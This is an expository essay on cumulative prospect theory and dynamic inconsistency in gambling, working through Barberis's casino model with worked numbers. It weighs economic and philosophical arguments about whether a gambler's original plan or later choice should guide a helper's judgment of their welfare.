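# Whether a gambler's plan or later choice shows what they really want

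## How a gambler comes to abandon their own plan

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose when the results depend on chance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 as a rival to expected utility theory, the standard account in economics. Under expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each level of wealth they might end up with, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, and picks the option with the largest total. In prospect theory, people instead consider gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They also respond to probabilities unevenly, giving an unlikely extreme result more weight than its true probability and a middling probability less, which is called probability weighting. Today "prospect theory" mostly refers to the cumulative version Kahneman and Tversky published in 1992.

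The theory explains one-off choices well, such as buying a lottery ticket or an insurance policy, but its predictions for a series of bets are stranger. Someone it describes can walk into a casino fully intending to leave if they start to lose, then lose and want to continue, even though they knew when they made the plan that they might lose. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, which means wanting something different at a later point from what one had planned for that point, although nothing unforeseen has come to light.

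The gambler's plan and later choice conflict, and only one of them can guide the next bet. Anyone who wants to do right by the gambler, whether a spouse, a financial adviser or software that learns what its user wants, has to decide which one to follow. Before asking which should count, it helps to work through the arithmetic behind the later choice.

### Values and weights

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, start with a value function, which turns a gain or loss of x into a number for how good or bad it seems:

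v(x) = x^α when x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α when x is below zero

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets the curvature. Because it is below 1, the second dollar won adds a little less than the first, and the second dollar lost hurts a little less. This makes people cautious with gains and willing to gamble to escape a loss. The number λ, above 1, measures loss aversion, so a loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size.

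Probabilities go through a function of their own:

w(P) = P^δ / [P^δ + (1 − P)^δ]^(1/δ)

When δ is 1, the formula leaves P unchanged. Lower values of δ raise small probabilities and reduce medium and large ones, but probabilities of 0 and 1 stay the same.

The function does not apply to each result separately, and here the word "cumulative" earns its place. To find the weight of a particular gain, take the chance of doing at least that well and the chance of doing strictly better, put each through w, and subtract:

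π(gain) = w(chance of this gain or better) − w(chance of better)

Similarly, the weight of a loss is w of the probability of "this loss or worse" minus w of the probability of "worse". No result is better than the best or worse than the worst, so each of these two gets w of its own probability, and the bend in w applies to them in full. The value of a gamble is the sum of each v(x) times its weight.

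Tversky and Kahneman fitted these curves to data from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure sums in three one-hour sessions. The typical student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payout. Typical valuations were $36 for a 50% chance and $78 for a 95% chance, both well below the average payout. The median estimates were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ, with δ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

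None of this means that people have the odds wrong. A buyer of a one-in-a-thousand ticket, in this theory, knows that the chance is one in a thousand and wants the ticket anyway. (Whether wanting it on those terms is itself a kind of error is a separate dispute.)

### Two fair bets

The smallest game in which a plan can go wrong has two bets. A casino offers an even chance of winning or losing 1. Win or lose, it then offers the same bet once more before closing. The gambler may decline either bet and go home. They judge the evening by how much they have won or lost in total since they arrived. In this example, the gambler has a curvature of 0.95, a weighting parameter of 0.5 for both gains and losses, and loss aversion of 1.4.

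Only two probability weights matter. An even chance gets w(1/2) = 0.354, well under a half, and a one-in-four chance gets w(1/4) = 0.268, a little over a quarter. A win of 2 has a value of 2^0.95, or 1.932.

Before playing, the gambler has five possible plans. Two of them have names used throughout the literature. A loss-exit strategy means stopping early after losses and playing on after gains, and a gain-exit strategy is the reverse.

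| Plan | Possible results | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 for certain | 0 |
| One bet, then leave | +1 (1/2), −1 (1/2) | −0.141 |
| Loss-exit | +2 (1/4), 0 (1/4), −1 (1/2) | +0.023 |
| Play both rounds regardless | +2 (1/4), 0 (1/2), −2 (1/4) | −0.207 |
| Gain-exit | +1 (1/2), 0 (1/4), −2 (1/4) | −0.371 |

The loss-exit figure comes from a win of 2 at weight 0.268, which contributes 0.518, and a loss of 1 at weight 0.354, which subtracts 0.495 after loss aversion. The total, 0.023, is small, but it is the only positive number in the column. This gambler would refuse either a single bet or two bets taken as a block. They start only because they can stop after the first bet. Stopping after a loss makes the two symmetrical bets resemble a lottery ticket, with a small capped loss and a larger possible prize.

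So they go in, planning to play on if they win the first bet. Suppose they win it. Stopping now means going home with 1 for certain, which has a value of 1.000. Playing on means an even chance of 2 or nothing, which has a value of 1.932 × 0.354, or 0.683, so they abandon the plan and stop.

If they lose instead, their plan is to leave, which means accepting a loss of 1, valued at −1.400. Playing on means an even chance of getting back to zero or ending 2 down, valued at −0.956. Playing on has the less negative value, so they abandon the plan.

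Across the two branches, the gambler's choices amount to the gain-exit strategy. When they walked in, they ranked it last of the five, 0.371 below staying at home, but they end up following it by choosing what looks best to them at every step.

### Halving the odds, from far and from near

When the first bet resolves, only the probability of each final result changes. The gambler's α, δ and λ stay the same throughout, and the reference point remains the money they arrived with.

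Playing on after a win always means trading some chance of 1 for half that chance of 2. When the gambler plans at the door, the choice is between an even chance of 1 and a one-in-four chance of 2. Halving the chance lowers its weight by about a quarter, from 0.354 to 0.268, and a prize nearly twice as valuable easily makes up for that. Once the gambler has won the first bet, the choice is between a certain 1 and an even chance of 2. Halving the chance now lowers its weight by almost two thirds, from 1 to 0.354, and a prize of 2 can't make up for that.

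The same calculation applies to losses, with the signs reversed. When the gambler arrives, playing on after a loss looks terrible, because it doubles the possible loss but takes only a quarter off that loss's weight. After the gambler has lost, playing on takes almost two thirds off the weight of losing and offers a chance to get back to zero. The larger loss looked so bad at first because it was unlikely, and rare extreme results get extra weight. It lost that extra weight as it became more likely.

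In a two-round game the rarest result still has a probability of one in four, so its weight is only slightly inflated (0.268 against 0.25), and the gambler's change of plan comes mostly from the deflated weight of the even chance. Longer games show the inflation more clearly. With the same δ, the one-in-32 chance of winning five fair bets in a row gets a weight of 0.131, more than four times its probability. After four wins, the chance of completing the run is one in two, and its weight is 0.354, less than its probability. The gambler is now one win away from the prize that drew them in, but no longer finds the last bet worth making.

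A gambler will chase a loss only if their reference point also stays fixed at the wealth they had when they arrived. If they reset it to their new, lower wealth after losing the first bet, the second would be an ordinary single bet worth −0.141 to them, and they would go home. Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, defends the assumption of a fixed reference point by noting that people ask a friend back from the casino "How much did you win?", meaning over the whole visit.

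### Why expected utility has no such quarrel

An expected-utility gambler who cares only about where they end up never comes to prefer abandoning their plan, whatever their taste for risk. Suppose U(x) is their utility from ending the evening with winnings of x. At the door, playing on after a win contributes ¼U(2) + ¼U(0) to the value of the plan, and stopping contributes ½U(1). After the win, playing on is worth ½U(2) + ½U(0), and stopping is worth U(1). Both values have doubled, so the option that was better at the door is still better after the win.

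The doubling works because expected utility multiplies by the probabilities themselves, and a one-in-four chance is half of a one-in-two chance. Weights don't preserve this ratio. An even chance of an even chance would get 0.354 × 0.354, or 0.125, if the gambler weighted it in two stages, but it gets 0.268 when the gambler weights it all at once at the door.

The curved value function determines which way the later choice leans, but it also needs probability weighting to produce a conflict with the plan. If δ is set to 1 in the example, so that probabilities count at face value, and everything else stays the same, every way of playing has a value below zero and the gambler stays home. If someone made them play anyway, they would plan the gain-exit strategy (−0.176, against −0.217 for loss-exit) and follow it at the table.

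People break the rule behind the doubling outside casinos too. This rule, the independence axiom, says that where two options share a part, the shared part should not affect the choice between them. Tversky and Kahneman tested it on 156 money managers at a workshop, with payments that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. The managers first chose between a sure $25,000 and a prospect that paid $25,000 on a small movement, nothing on a middling one and $75,000 on a large one, and 68% took the sure sum. The other choice removed the $25,000 for a small movement from both options, leaving $25,000 on a middling or large movement against $75,000 on a large one only. Now 77% preferred the chance of $75,000. Over half the managers, 53%, made both of these choices, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. In the casino, the shared part is the branch the gambler did not go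 down. A gambler planning at the door still takes that branch into account, but by the second bet it is no longer possible, and the gambler weighs the remaining outcomes differently.

### Barberis's casino

The two-round example is the smallest version of Barberis's model, and its result is sensitive to the gambler's loss aversion, λ. Barberis solves this case exactly and finds that a gambler enters with a loss-exit plan when K = 2^α × w(1/4) / w(1/2) is greater than λ. In our example K is 1.464, so the gambler enters with λ at 1.4 but would stay out at 1.5. For the median student in the 1992 study, taking δ as 0.65 for both gains and losses, K is about 1.23 and λ is 2.25, so they would stay out by a wide margin. Entry is difficult to produce in this case because two fair bets leave little room to create a small chance of a large win.

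In Barberis's main model, the casino offers up to five even bets of $10, and the gambler may leave after any of them. This longer game can attract the gambler with λ = 1.5 who turned down the short one. A simple plan is to leave after losing the first bet, or whenever winnings later fall back to zero, and otherwise to stay to the end. With money measured in units of one bet, the one-in-32 chance of winning all five bets adds 0.605 to the plan's value, while the even chance of losing the first bet subtracts only 0.530. The chance of winning all five therefore outweighs the possible loss by itself, which makes the plan worth taking.

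The gambler then reverses their plan, much as before. After four wins, going home with 4 has a value of 3.732 to them, while taking the fifth bet for a chance at the 5 they had hoped for has a value of 3.467, so they leave. Barberis finds a sharper difference between plan and behavior when the gambler is losing, because they gamble at every point where they had planned not to.

To test how much this depends on the numbers chosen, Barberis ran the model on 8,000 parameter sets, combining 20 values of α between 0 and 1, 20 of δ between 0.3 and 1, and 20 of λ between 1 and 4. The gambler enters the casino in 1,813 of them. In 1,021 of those, the gambler arrives with a loss-exit plan, meaning they expect to stay longer on evenings when they leave with a gain than on evenings when they leave with a loss. In all 1,021, the gambler then does roughly the opposite. In the other 792, the gambler plans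 to take small wins and sit out losses, and more or less does so. These 792 sets mostly lie far from the 1992 estimates, with very low loss aversion, very strong curvature or hardly any weighting.

The figure of 1,021 in 8,000 is a share of a grid of parameter values, which was not sampled from a population, so it does not estimate a share of gamblers. It does show that the reversal does not depend on a narrow choice of parameters, since in this model everyone who enters with a loss-exit plan abandons it. The median student's parameters are not among the 1,813 combinations for which the gambler enters, because five rounds are too few to tempt someone with that much loss aversion. Barberis shows that 26 rounds are enough.

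Going much beyond five rounds was hard at first, because Barberis searched through every possible plan and the number of plans grows very quickly with each round. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (Hu, Obłój and Zhou, 2021) reports that this search took 39 seconds for five rounds and 27 hours for seven, and would have taken some 300 days for eight. The paper makes the problem tractable by letting the gambler toss a coin to decide whether to stop. In Barberis's five-round case, the resulting plan matches the original except at two points, where the gambler stops with a probability below 4%. The paper then extends the analysis to 20 rounds and finds that a gambler who enters without foreseeing the reversal takes gains early and never stops at a loss.

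Real casinos do not offer fair bets, but Barberis got similar results with a 46% chance of winning each bet. In a variant with no closing time and a 45% chance, the gambler with λ at 1.5 plans to play until they are $70 up or $10 down, which by the standard formula gives them about a 5.6% chance of winning the $70. If they lose the $10, they keep playing until they reach the loss limit imposed by the model, $1,000. Hu and Zhou's *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (2026) solves the unfair game for a gambler who can keep to the plan. When the odds are poor, the gambler plans to quit after smaller losses. When the odds are poor enough, they don't play at all and so have no plan to abandon, but moderately poor odds don't protect people in this way.

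In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) found that real people make the same reversal, both in experiments and as customers of a brokerage.

### Knowing about it, and being able to do something about it

The gambler described so far does not foresee the reversal, and Barberis calls such a gambler naive. Some naive gamblers have no idea that they will want to abandon the plan, while others expect the temptation but wrongly believe they will resist it. Barberis suspects that the second kind take far longer to learn, because people keep trusting their future self-control even after it has failed them many times.

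A sophisticated gambler can predict whether they will place another bet mid-game. If they cannot commit themselves to a plan in advance, they must reason backwards from the last round. In the two-round game, they know they will stop after a win and play on after a loss, so they cannot follow the loss-exit plan, valued at +0.023. They can only choose between the gain-exit strategy, valued at −0.371, and staying out, valued at 0, so they stay out. In the five-round model, this gambler enters for only 753 of the 8,000 parameter sets, all of them cases where the gain-exit strategy appeals from the start. Barberis suggests, a little speculatively, that this kind of reasoning may be part of why most Americans do not gamble in casinos.

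A third gambler is just as clear-sighted but has a way to bind themselves. They enter the casino for the same 1,813 parameter sets as the naive gambler and make the same plans, but they carry them out. Barberis's example of a binding device is taking a small amount of cash and leaving the bank card at home, which sets a limit the later self cannot change. Such devices mostly limit losses. It is harder to think of one that keeps a winner gambling, though Barberis notes that casinos help by offering free meals and rooms to people who are ahead.

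In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) model a naive gambler who observes their own behavior, expects to repeat it, and makes a new plan with that in mind. With T rounds of betting, the naive gambler becomes the sophisticated one after at most T − 1 such revisions, and stronger weighting means more revisions. In the two-round game, the gambler decides to stay away after a single revision. Only the binding device, not this kind of learning, makes the gambler keep to the original plan.

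The difference between the three affects how much they lose when the odds favour the house. In one of Barberis's examples, with five $10 bets at a 46.5% chance of winning, a gambler who kept to the plan would lose $1.43 on average. Naive gamblers lose $2.57 on average because they stay longer than they planned. After paying the cost of serving its customers, the casino in that example loses money on those who keep to their plans and makes it up on those who don't.

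### What they will do, and what would serve them

In the two-round game, a gambler who is 1 down when the casino offers the second bet must choose whether to take it. This choice is called the continuation decision here. Someone who knows the gambler's parameters, and knows that the gambler has no hard limit, can predict with confidence that the gambler will take the bet. Every part of the model contributes to that prediction, and the model was built to make predictions. Tversky and Kahneman offered the theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", meaning that it describes how people choose and makes no claim about how they should.

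Someone who wants to help the gambler needs to know whether the gambler is better off making the second bet. They can't learn that from a prediction of what the gambler will do, even a perfect one.

In the table of five plans, the gain-exit strategy is worth −0.371 and the loss-exit strategy +0.023, so the gambler who plays on seems to be worse off. Those values use the earlier self's weights, before play begins. With the later self's weights, playing is worth −0.956 and leaving −1.400, so sticking to the plan is worse. Both pairs of values come from the same formula with the same three parameters, none of which marks either pair as what the gambler really wants.

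Average winnings don't settle the question here either, because the bets are fair and every plan in the table averages zero. The loss-exit and gain-exit strategies also last equally long, a round and a half on average. They differ only in the shape of the risk, since loss-exit gives a small chance of a larger win and gain-exit a small chance of a larger loss, and the two selves rank these risks differently. If the odds were unfair, the helper would also have to consider that extra rounds cost money. But the gambler knew the odds and chose to play anyway, so the average loss cannot be all they care about.

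The helper lacks a welfare criterion, which is a rule for judging which outcomes are better for a person, given what their choices reveal. If the criterion favors the plan the gambler made at the door, the helper should get them out of the casino now, over their objections, but if it favors their choice at the table, the helper should let them bet.

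## The case for following the plan

Over a hundred evenings of the two-round game, a gambler who follows the loss-exit strategy can expect to win 2 on about 25 evenings, break even on 25 and lose 1 on 50. A gambler who follows the gain-exit strategy can expect to win 1 on about 50 evenings, break even on 25 and lose 2 on 25. The earlier self, meaning the gambler while still making the plan, compares these two sets of results and prefers the first. The later self decides one bet at a time and never compares them. Those separate decisions add up to the second set of results, but the gambler never chose it over the first.

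The main argument for following the plan is that the earlier self considers the whole range of outcomes, which only a plan can shape. The gambler has a one-in-four chance of winning 2, with a loss of no more than 1, only if they will play on after a win and leave after a loss. Many people like that pattern of outcomes for its own sake. When Heimer and colleagues offered one-off lotteries that copied the outcomes of people's plans and of their actual play, about three-quarters of those who took a lottery chose the one that copied the plans.

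The later self can reply that tonight the first coin has already landed, so evenings that did not happen should not affect the next bet.

### Risk already run

The best-known argument for following the plan comes from the economist Mark Machina. His *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) defends the rivals of expected utility theory against the charge that people who follow those theories make plans and then break them.

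Howard Raiffa had made that charge in 1968 with a story about an urn, which Lotito retells in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed prize. A white ball gives the player a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 the player announces what they will choose if they draw white, at 9:00 they draw, and at 9:05 they choose. Raiffa thought that the choice should not depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and that the player should not choose differently at 9:05 from what they announced at 8:55. But anyone who agrees with him on both points has accepted the independence axiom, which people often break.

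Machina kept the preferences and looked for the extra premise. Suppose someone prefers A to B when those are the only options, but prefers a chance of B to an equal chance of A when the remaining probability goes to some third thing, Q. The gambler who loses the first bet has these preferences, where A is playing on, B is leaving 1 down, and Q is the even chance of 2 or 0 they would have had after a win. Before the first coin lands, they plan to choose B if they lose.

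Predicting that they will then switch to A requires assuming that they treat the rest of the game as a new problem and ignore Q. Machina called this assumption consequentialism (not the moral theory of that name). Non-expected-utility preferences do not require it. A person can instead apply the same formula to the entire original gamble, including the part that did not come true, and they will then rank the options exactly as they did at the start. Lotito quotes Machina as saying that a risk someone bore but that did not come true is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant.

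Here is what that does to the two-round game.

| After the first bet | Option | Value as a fresh problem | Value with the risk already run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Leave | −1.400 | +0.023 |
| Lost | Play on | −0.956 | −0.207 |
| Won | Play on | 0.683 | +0.023 |
| Won | Leave | 1.000 | −0.141 |

The last column assumes that the gambler would have kept to the plan if the first coin had landed the other way. Dropping that assumption changes the numbers but not which option is better. So a gambler who takes into account the risk already taken leaves after a loss and plays on after a win, as planned. Barberis notes that in his casino this gambler behaves just like one with a binding device, without needing to leave the bank card at home.

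This shows that someone can weight probabilities unevenly and still keep to their plans, which answers Raiffa. It is less clear whether it also shows that the later self is mistaken. Real gamblers mostly do start afresh, and that is an error only if the formula should apply to the whole evening rather than to what remains of it. Prospect theory does not settle that question. Barberis suggests an answer only tentatively, in a footnote. On one interpretation, he writes, the earlier self "disapproves" of the later one, and one could justify the disapproval by saying that the later self wrongly ignores risk already borne.

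The argument also implies that two people with the same tastes, the same money and the same bet in front of them should sometimes do opposite things. In one example, both are 1 down since they arrived and face one last even bet. One lost the 1 on a coin flip, and the other paid it as an unavoidable entrance fee. On Machina's account, the first should leave. The second ran no earlier risk, so they should compare −1.400 with −0.956 and play. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks, as the economist Peter Hammond did, that only the consequences of an act should count. A supporter of the plan can answer that the two people had different evenings, and that someone who cares about the shape of a risk has reason to care which risks they ran. This answer will probably convince only people who found the hundred evenings persuasive.

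### Acting on a resolution

The philosopher Edward McClennen explained the same behavior differently. His "resolute" chooser admits that they would choose otherwise if they met the remaining options fresh, but follows the plan because they resolved to. Lotito treats this model and Machina's as substantially equivalent, and their choices do match, but the gamblers' motives differ. Machina's gambler wants to leave after a loss, having considered everything he thinks matters. McClennen's can be tempted by the second bet and still leave, which is closer to what most of us mean by sticking to a plan.

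McClennen's argument is practical. Many people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, but would take $2,400 for certain over a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Suppose they first face a draw that they have a 34% chance of surviving, and choose between these last two options only if they survive. A sophisticated person foresees that they would take the certain $2,400, so they give up on the $2,500. If someone offers them a different gamble at the start, with a 34% chance of $2,401 and $1 otherwise, they take it. They like this gamble less than the one they gave up, which only their own later choice kept them from getting. A resolute person plans to go for the $2,500 and follows the plan after the draw, so they get the gamble they liked best.

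In the two-round game, resolve likewise lets the gambler carry out the plan to stop after a loss, which the sophisticated gambler has to give up. But that plan is best only by the earlier self's weights, and a resolute gambler who has just lost chooses what now looks to them like the worse option. So resolve benefits someone who already agrees that the earlier self's weights are the right standard, but the practical argument gives no independent reason to agree.

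### The long-run self

Economists who study saving, dieting and procrastination see a similar conflict, and many of them side with the plan. They usually model it as present bias, an extra pull toward whatever is immediate. In the model, a person multiplies every later cost or benefit by a number β, below 1, in addition to any ordinary discounting for delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue for judging such a person's welfare by "long-run utility", which amounts to setting β to 1. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but conjecture that this one will come to seem the best single choice.

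An example from an earlier paper by O'Donoghue and Rabin shows the appeal of following the plan. On February 1, almost everyone would choose to do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 rather than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 arrives, most people put the work off. Suppose β, the weight a person gives to future hours relative to present ones, is 0.8, and there is no other discounting. In February both jobs are in the future, so they count as 5.6 and 6.4 hours, and the person prefers the shorter one. On April 1 the shorter job counts as the full 7 hours against 6.4, so the person waits. The long-run criterion sets β to 1, which makes the comparison 7 against 8 hours on any date and favors the February choice.

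The gambler at the door is already weighting probabilities while planning, which makes their position different from the February self's. In February, both jobs are far enough away that present bias shrinks them by the same factor, so the person chooses as someone without the bias would. Much the same holds for lifetime saving. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, note that the first self's plan and an unbiased self's plan are virtually indistinguishable when there are many periods and β has a typical value.

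The proper counterpart of setting β to 1 is setting δ to 1, so that probabilities count at face value. In the two-round example, a gambler with δ = 1 stays home, and if they had to play, they would follow the gain-exit strategy, as the later self does. By the long-run criterion, then, the gambler should not visit the casino, but once they are at the table, the later choice is slightly better than the plan.

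Present bias also predicts different behavior. Heimer and colleagues point out that it might keep people gambling longer than they intended, but would not make them plan to stop after losses and then stop after gains instead. In the model, the second bet doesn't offer the later self a more immediate reward, because both selves care only about the total at the end of the evening.

A supporter of the plan can give up the analogy and keep the conclusion. In this version, the earlier self is as fond of long shots as anyone, but that fondness is a preference for a certain pattern of results over the whole evening. The earlier self has authority because only a plan can satisfy that preference. This defense depends entirely on Machina's argument, and it requires probability weighting to be a preference worth satisfying. Heimer and colleagues are less sure that it is, and describe both planned and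 actual choices as driven by "non-normative factors".

### Why the casino door?

Caliendo and Findley quote the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who complain that judging welfare by the original plan means guarding the interests of "nonexistent former selves". Another difficulty is that a person has many former selves.

Suppose the gambler's loss aversion is 1.5 instead of 1.4, and they need a lift from a friend who has an even chance of being free. The day before, the loss-exit plan offers a one-in-eight chance of winning 2 and a one-in-four chance of losing 1. They value this at +0.009 and plan to go. The friend turns up, but at the door the gambler values the plan at −0.013 and goes home without placing a bet.

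The example involves tiny amounts, but it is awkward for Machina's side. The gambler had also already run the risk of having no lift, so anyone who applies the argument consistently has to conclude that the gambler should go in. The same reasoning applies to every earlier uncertainty, back to a time before the gambler had heard of the casino.

McClennen's version has a better answer. A resolute person is bound by a plan they actually adopted, and in the main example the gambler adopted theirs at the door and placed the first bet relying on it. A ranking they would have given the day before, if asked, is not a resolution, so the regress stops. But if the gambler did make a firm plan the day before, then the self at the door is a later self, and the plan made there has no special standing.

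A gambler's feelings a week later are not much of a guide to whether chasing a loss was a good idea, because by then they know how the coins fell. They are pleased if they chased the loss and got back to zero, and sorry if they finished 2 down. But a regular gambler is also planning the next visit by then. They are considering the whole evening again, and if their tastes are the same, they will make the same plan. Regular gamblers keep returning to the view they had before they started playing, which is a better reason to favor that view than the fact that it came first.

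Caliendo and Findley have another reply to the critics, which is strong in the case of saving. A saver with present bias keeps wanting to spend more than planned out of what they have left, but at every later age they also wish they had saved more when younger. In the paper's simulations, every self prefers the original plan to what actually happens, whatever weight it gives to past consumption, so nobody has to rank the selves. Even selves that give the past no weight gain something, though for some of them following the plan closes only 6% of the gap between the actual path and the one they would have chosen.

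This does not carry over to the casino. The self who has won would rather leave than follow the plan, and the self who has lost would rather keep playing. An older saver benefits from what the younger one put aside, but only one of the gambler's two selves exists on any given evening, and neither gains anything when the other keeps to the plan.

### When the reasons have gone

The gambler accepted a plan that included leaving after a loss because it offered a chance of winning 2. After losing the first bet, they can no longer win 2, and leaving won't change that. This raises the question of whether a plan still binds someone who no longer accepts the reasons for it.

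One reply is that leaving is like paying an insurance bill that falls due at the end of a year without a fire. The customer would rather not pay, but the cover was real while it lasted. Likewise, the gambler has already had their chance at 2, which was worth having only because they would stop at a loss of 1. But the customer owes the money to an insurer, while the gambler made a promise only to themselves, and people can usually release themselves from such promises.

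Lotito also retells Hammond's example of a potential addict, who wants to take a drug for a while and stop before it does them harm, but who will prefer to carry on once addicted. Most people would hesitate to let that later preference settle the matter, because the drug produced it. The gambler's tastes, however, haven't changed since they arrived, so there must be some other reason to favor their earlier plan.

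The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra call it "self-deceiving" to choose a plan knowing that one will later prefer to abandon it. That criticism is fair when a gambler is alone and has no way to commit to the plan, but it matters much less when someone else can enforce it. Heimer and colleagues found that people were more willing to start gambling when their plan was binding. Whether a gambler can carry out a plan is also a separate question from whether the plan is better.

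McClennen asks people to carry out their plans only when they have learned nothing new since making them. A gambler who spots the dealer cheating, or gets a call about an unexpected bill, can drop the plan and still be resolute in his sense.

### Winners have to follow it too

Following the plan sounds most attractive when a friend is leading a losing gambler away from the table. But a gambler who wins the first bet and wants to go home with 1 is also breaking the plan, so anyone who uses the plan as their welfare criterion has to want that gambler to stake the winnings on another coin flip.

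To follow the plan, the helper must also keep the gambler playing after a win. If the helper stops the gambler after a loss but lets them leave after a win, the gambler has in effect made a single bet, which the earlier self values at −0.141. That is better than the −0.371 they would get with no help, but worse than never having come. The gambler went in only for the chance of winning 2. If they had known at the door that they would be free to leave after a win, and would do so, they would have stayed at home.

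So casinos help the earlier self when they offer free meals and rooms to people who are ahead, at least when the bets are fair. Many people will object to this. But someone who would stop the loser and congratulate the winner on leaving is applying a criterion that doesn't come from the gambler's plan, perhaps that people should gamble less or avoid large losses. That criterion may well be better.

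In longer games, the gambler departs from the plan mostly when losing. In Barberis's five-round casino, a helper guided by the plan would mostly stop gamblers who were losing, but would have to persuade a gambler who had won four straight bets to make the fifth.

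## The case for following the choice made at the time

After losing the first bet of the two-round game, the gambler can stop and be 1 down, or play on and finish either level or 2 down. The chance of winning 2, which made the plan worth having, is gone. The gambler now knows everything they knew when they made the plan, and also how the first coin fell. They will have to live with the result, and they would rather play. A helper who stops them gives them the option they like less for the sake of a gamble that is already over.

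### Only what can still happen

Hammond has built a theory of rational choice on the view that only the consequences of an act should count. He draws a decision problem as a tree, with a branch for each choice and each chance outcome. Wherever the person now stands in the tree, he treats the part that lies ahead as a complete problem on its own. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin, 2019), he calls earlier plans "essentially irrelevant" once the person has reached the point the plans were about.

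If he is right, two people with the same tastes and the same remaining options should choose alike, however they got there. The gambler who lost 1 on a coin flip and the one who paid 1 at the entrance should both take the last bet. This makes the helper's job much simpler, because the helper only needs to know what the gambler likes, how far down the gambler is and what the casino is offering. A helper who accepted Machina's reply that a risk already run still counts would also have to find out what the gambler planned, how firmly, and which risks the gambler ran on the way.

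Hammond objects to Machina and McClennen on two grounds. The first is that both assume people can rank riskless outcomes in a consistent order, and Hammond's own argument for such an order relies on treating what remains of a decision problem as a new problem. He doesn't see why the past should matter only when there is risk. The second is that anyone facing a decision would have to worry about everything that came before it, including their past resolutions. He thinks a theory of this kind should count keeping or breaking a resolution as part of the outcome. The second objection seems to me more damaging to McClennen.

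A gambler who cares about keeping their word to themselves has a reason to leave, which the figure of −1.400 does not include. But they can weigh that reason when they make the later choice. If they do and still want to play, it is hard to see what further reason the resolution gives them to leave.

People may also see a choice more clearly once it is no longer part of a package. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own answers to hypothetical gambles broke the independence axiom, and he explained the error with a story that Hammond (2022) repeats in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and the buyer is inclined to take the radio because the extra looks small beside the total. Then it occurs to him that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage trusted this second judgment.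 The gambler's later self is like the man who already owns the car, because he considers the second bet on its own. Machina would answer that risks combine in ways that cars and radios don't.

Hammond calls the fresh start almost a tautology, because what the gambler decides at the table is what they will actually do. That is true of their behavior, but a helper can't use it to work out which choice would be better. For that, the argument must also assume that only what can still happen is worth caring about. Someone who cares about the pattern of risk over the whole evening will reject that assumption.

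### A person at a time

The philosopher Brian Hedden reaches a similar view in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He argues that the attitudes a person rationally ought to have now never depend directly on their earlier attitudes. Their past opinions can count as evidence, but only as other people's opinions do.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter. A woman enters it in New York, and it destroys her body and creates an exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as her. Hedden points out that we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe without settling this, because only the duplicate's evidence matters. He concludes that rational requirements can't depend on who is the same person as whom. He also argues that being rational means responding sensibly to the world from one's own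 perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind.

That paper is about belief, and extending it to plans requires further argument. Suppose the machine copies the gambler just after the first loss. It would be odd if the copy had to solve the problem of personal identity before deciding whether to bet. But whether the copy owes the original's debts seems to depend on who she is, and a resolution may be more like a debt than a belief. *A Reply to the Synchronist* raises a different objection, that some rational norms govern processes that take time and that Hedden's argument does not undermine them. Carrying out a plan could be such a process.

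Hedden's position at least removes the presumption that a person who disagrees with their past self must have made a mistake. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) say much the same about artificial agents in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, comparing the disagreement to one between two people.

### Choices as evidence

Many economists would favor the later choice on more practical grounds, because they can observe it. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend an economics that works from what people choose and leaves their mental processes to other fields. According to Dalton and Ghosal, standard welfare economics treats the preferences a person's choices reveal as the ones that represent their best interest. On this approach, a gambler who takes the second bet has shown that they prefer it, and their earlier plan counts only as an intention.

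Following the choice made at the time makes it harder for a helper to pass off their own tastes as the gambler's. But people can choose badly, and Dalton and Ghosal cite considerable evidence that they do so systematically. Schipper objects that even standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

The approach also favors the later self only when the earlier one has done nothing but plan. A gambler who leaves their bank card at home has also made a choice that an observer can see. If they later offer a friend $20 to fetch the card, the two choices conflict, and a rule of respecting choices doesn't rank them. Even placing the first bet is evidence for the plan, since this gambler wouldn't have bet without expecting to follow it. But an observer can conclude this only by knowing what the gambler expected, which is a fact about their mind.

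### Opportunity without a true self

The economist Robert Sugden would let the gambler play without claiming that playing is better for them. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are coherent. He starts from the view that opportunity and responsibility have moral value.

*Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden's reply to a critic, describes a person who regards any preference they will act on in the future as their own, including ones they would rather not have. If the gambler at the door thinks this way, they see the later self who will want to chase a loss as themselves, and they want to be free to chase it. They also want to be free to leave after a win, so a helper who agrees with Sugden never has to talk a winner into another bet.

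The helper also doesn't have to look for a true self behind the two selves that disagree. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize behavioral economists who treat departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and then try to reconstruct the underlying preferences.

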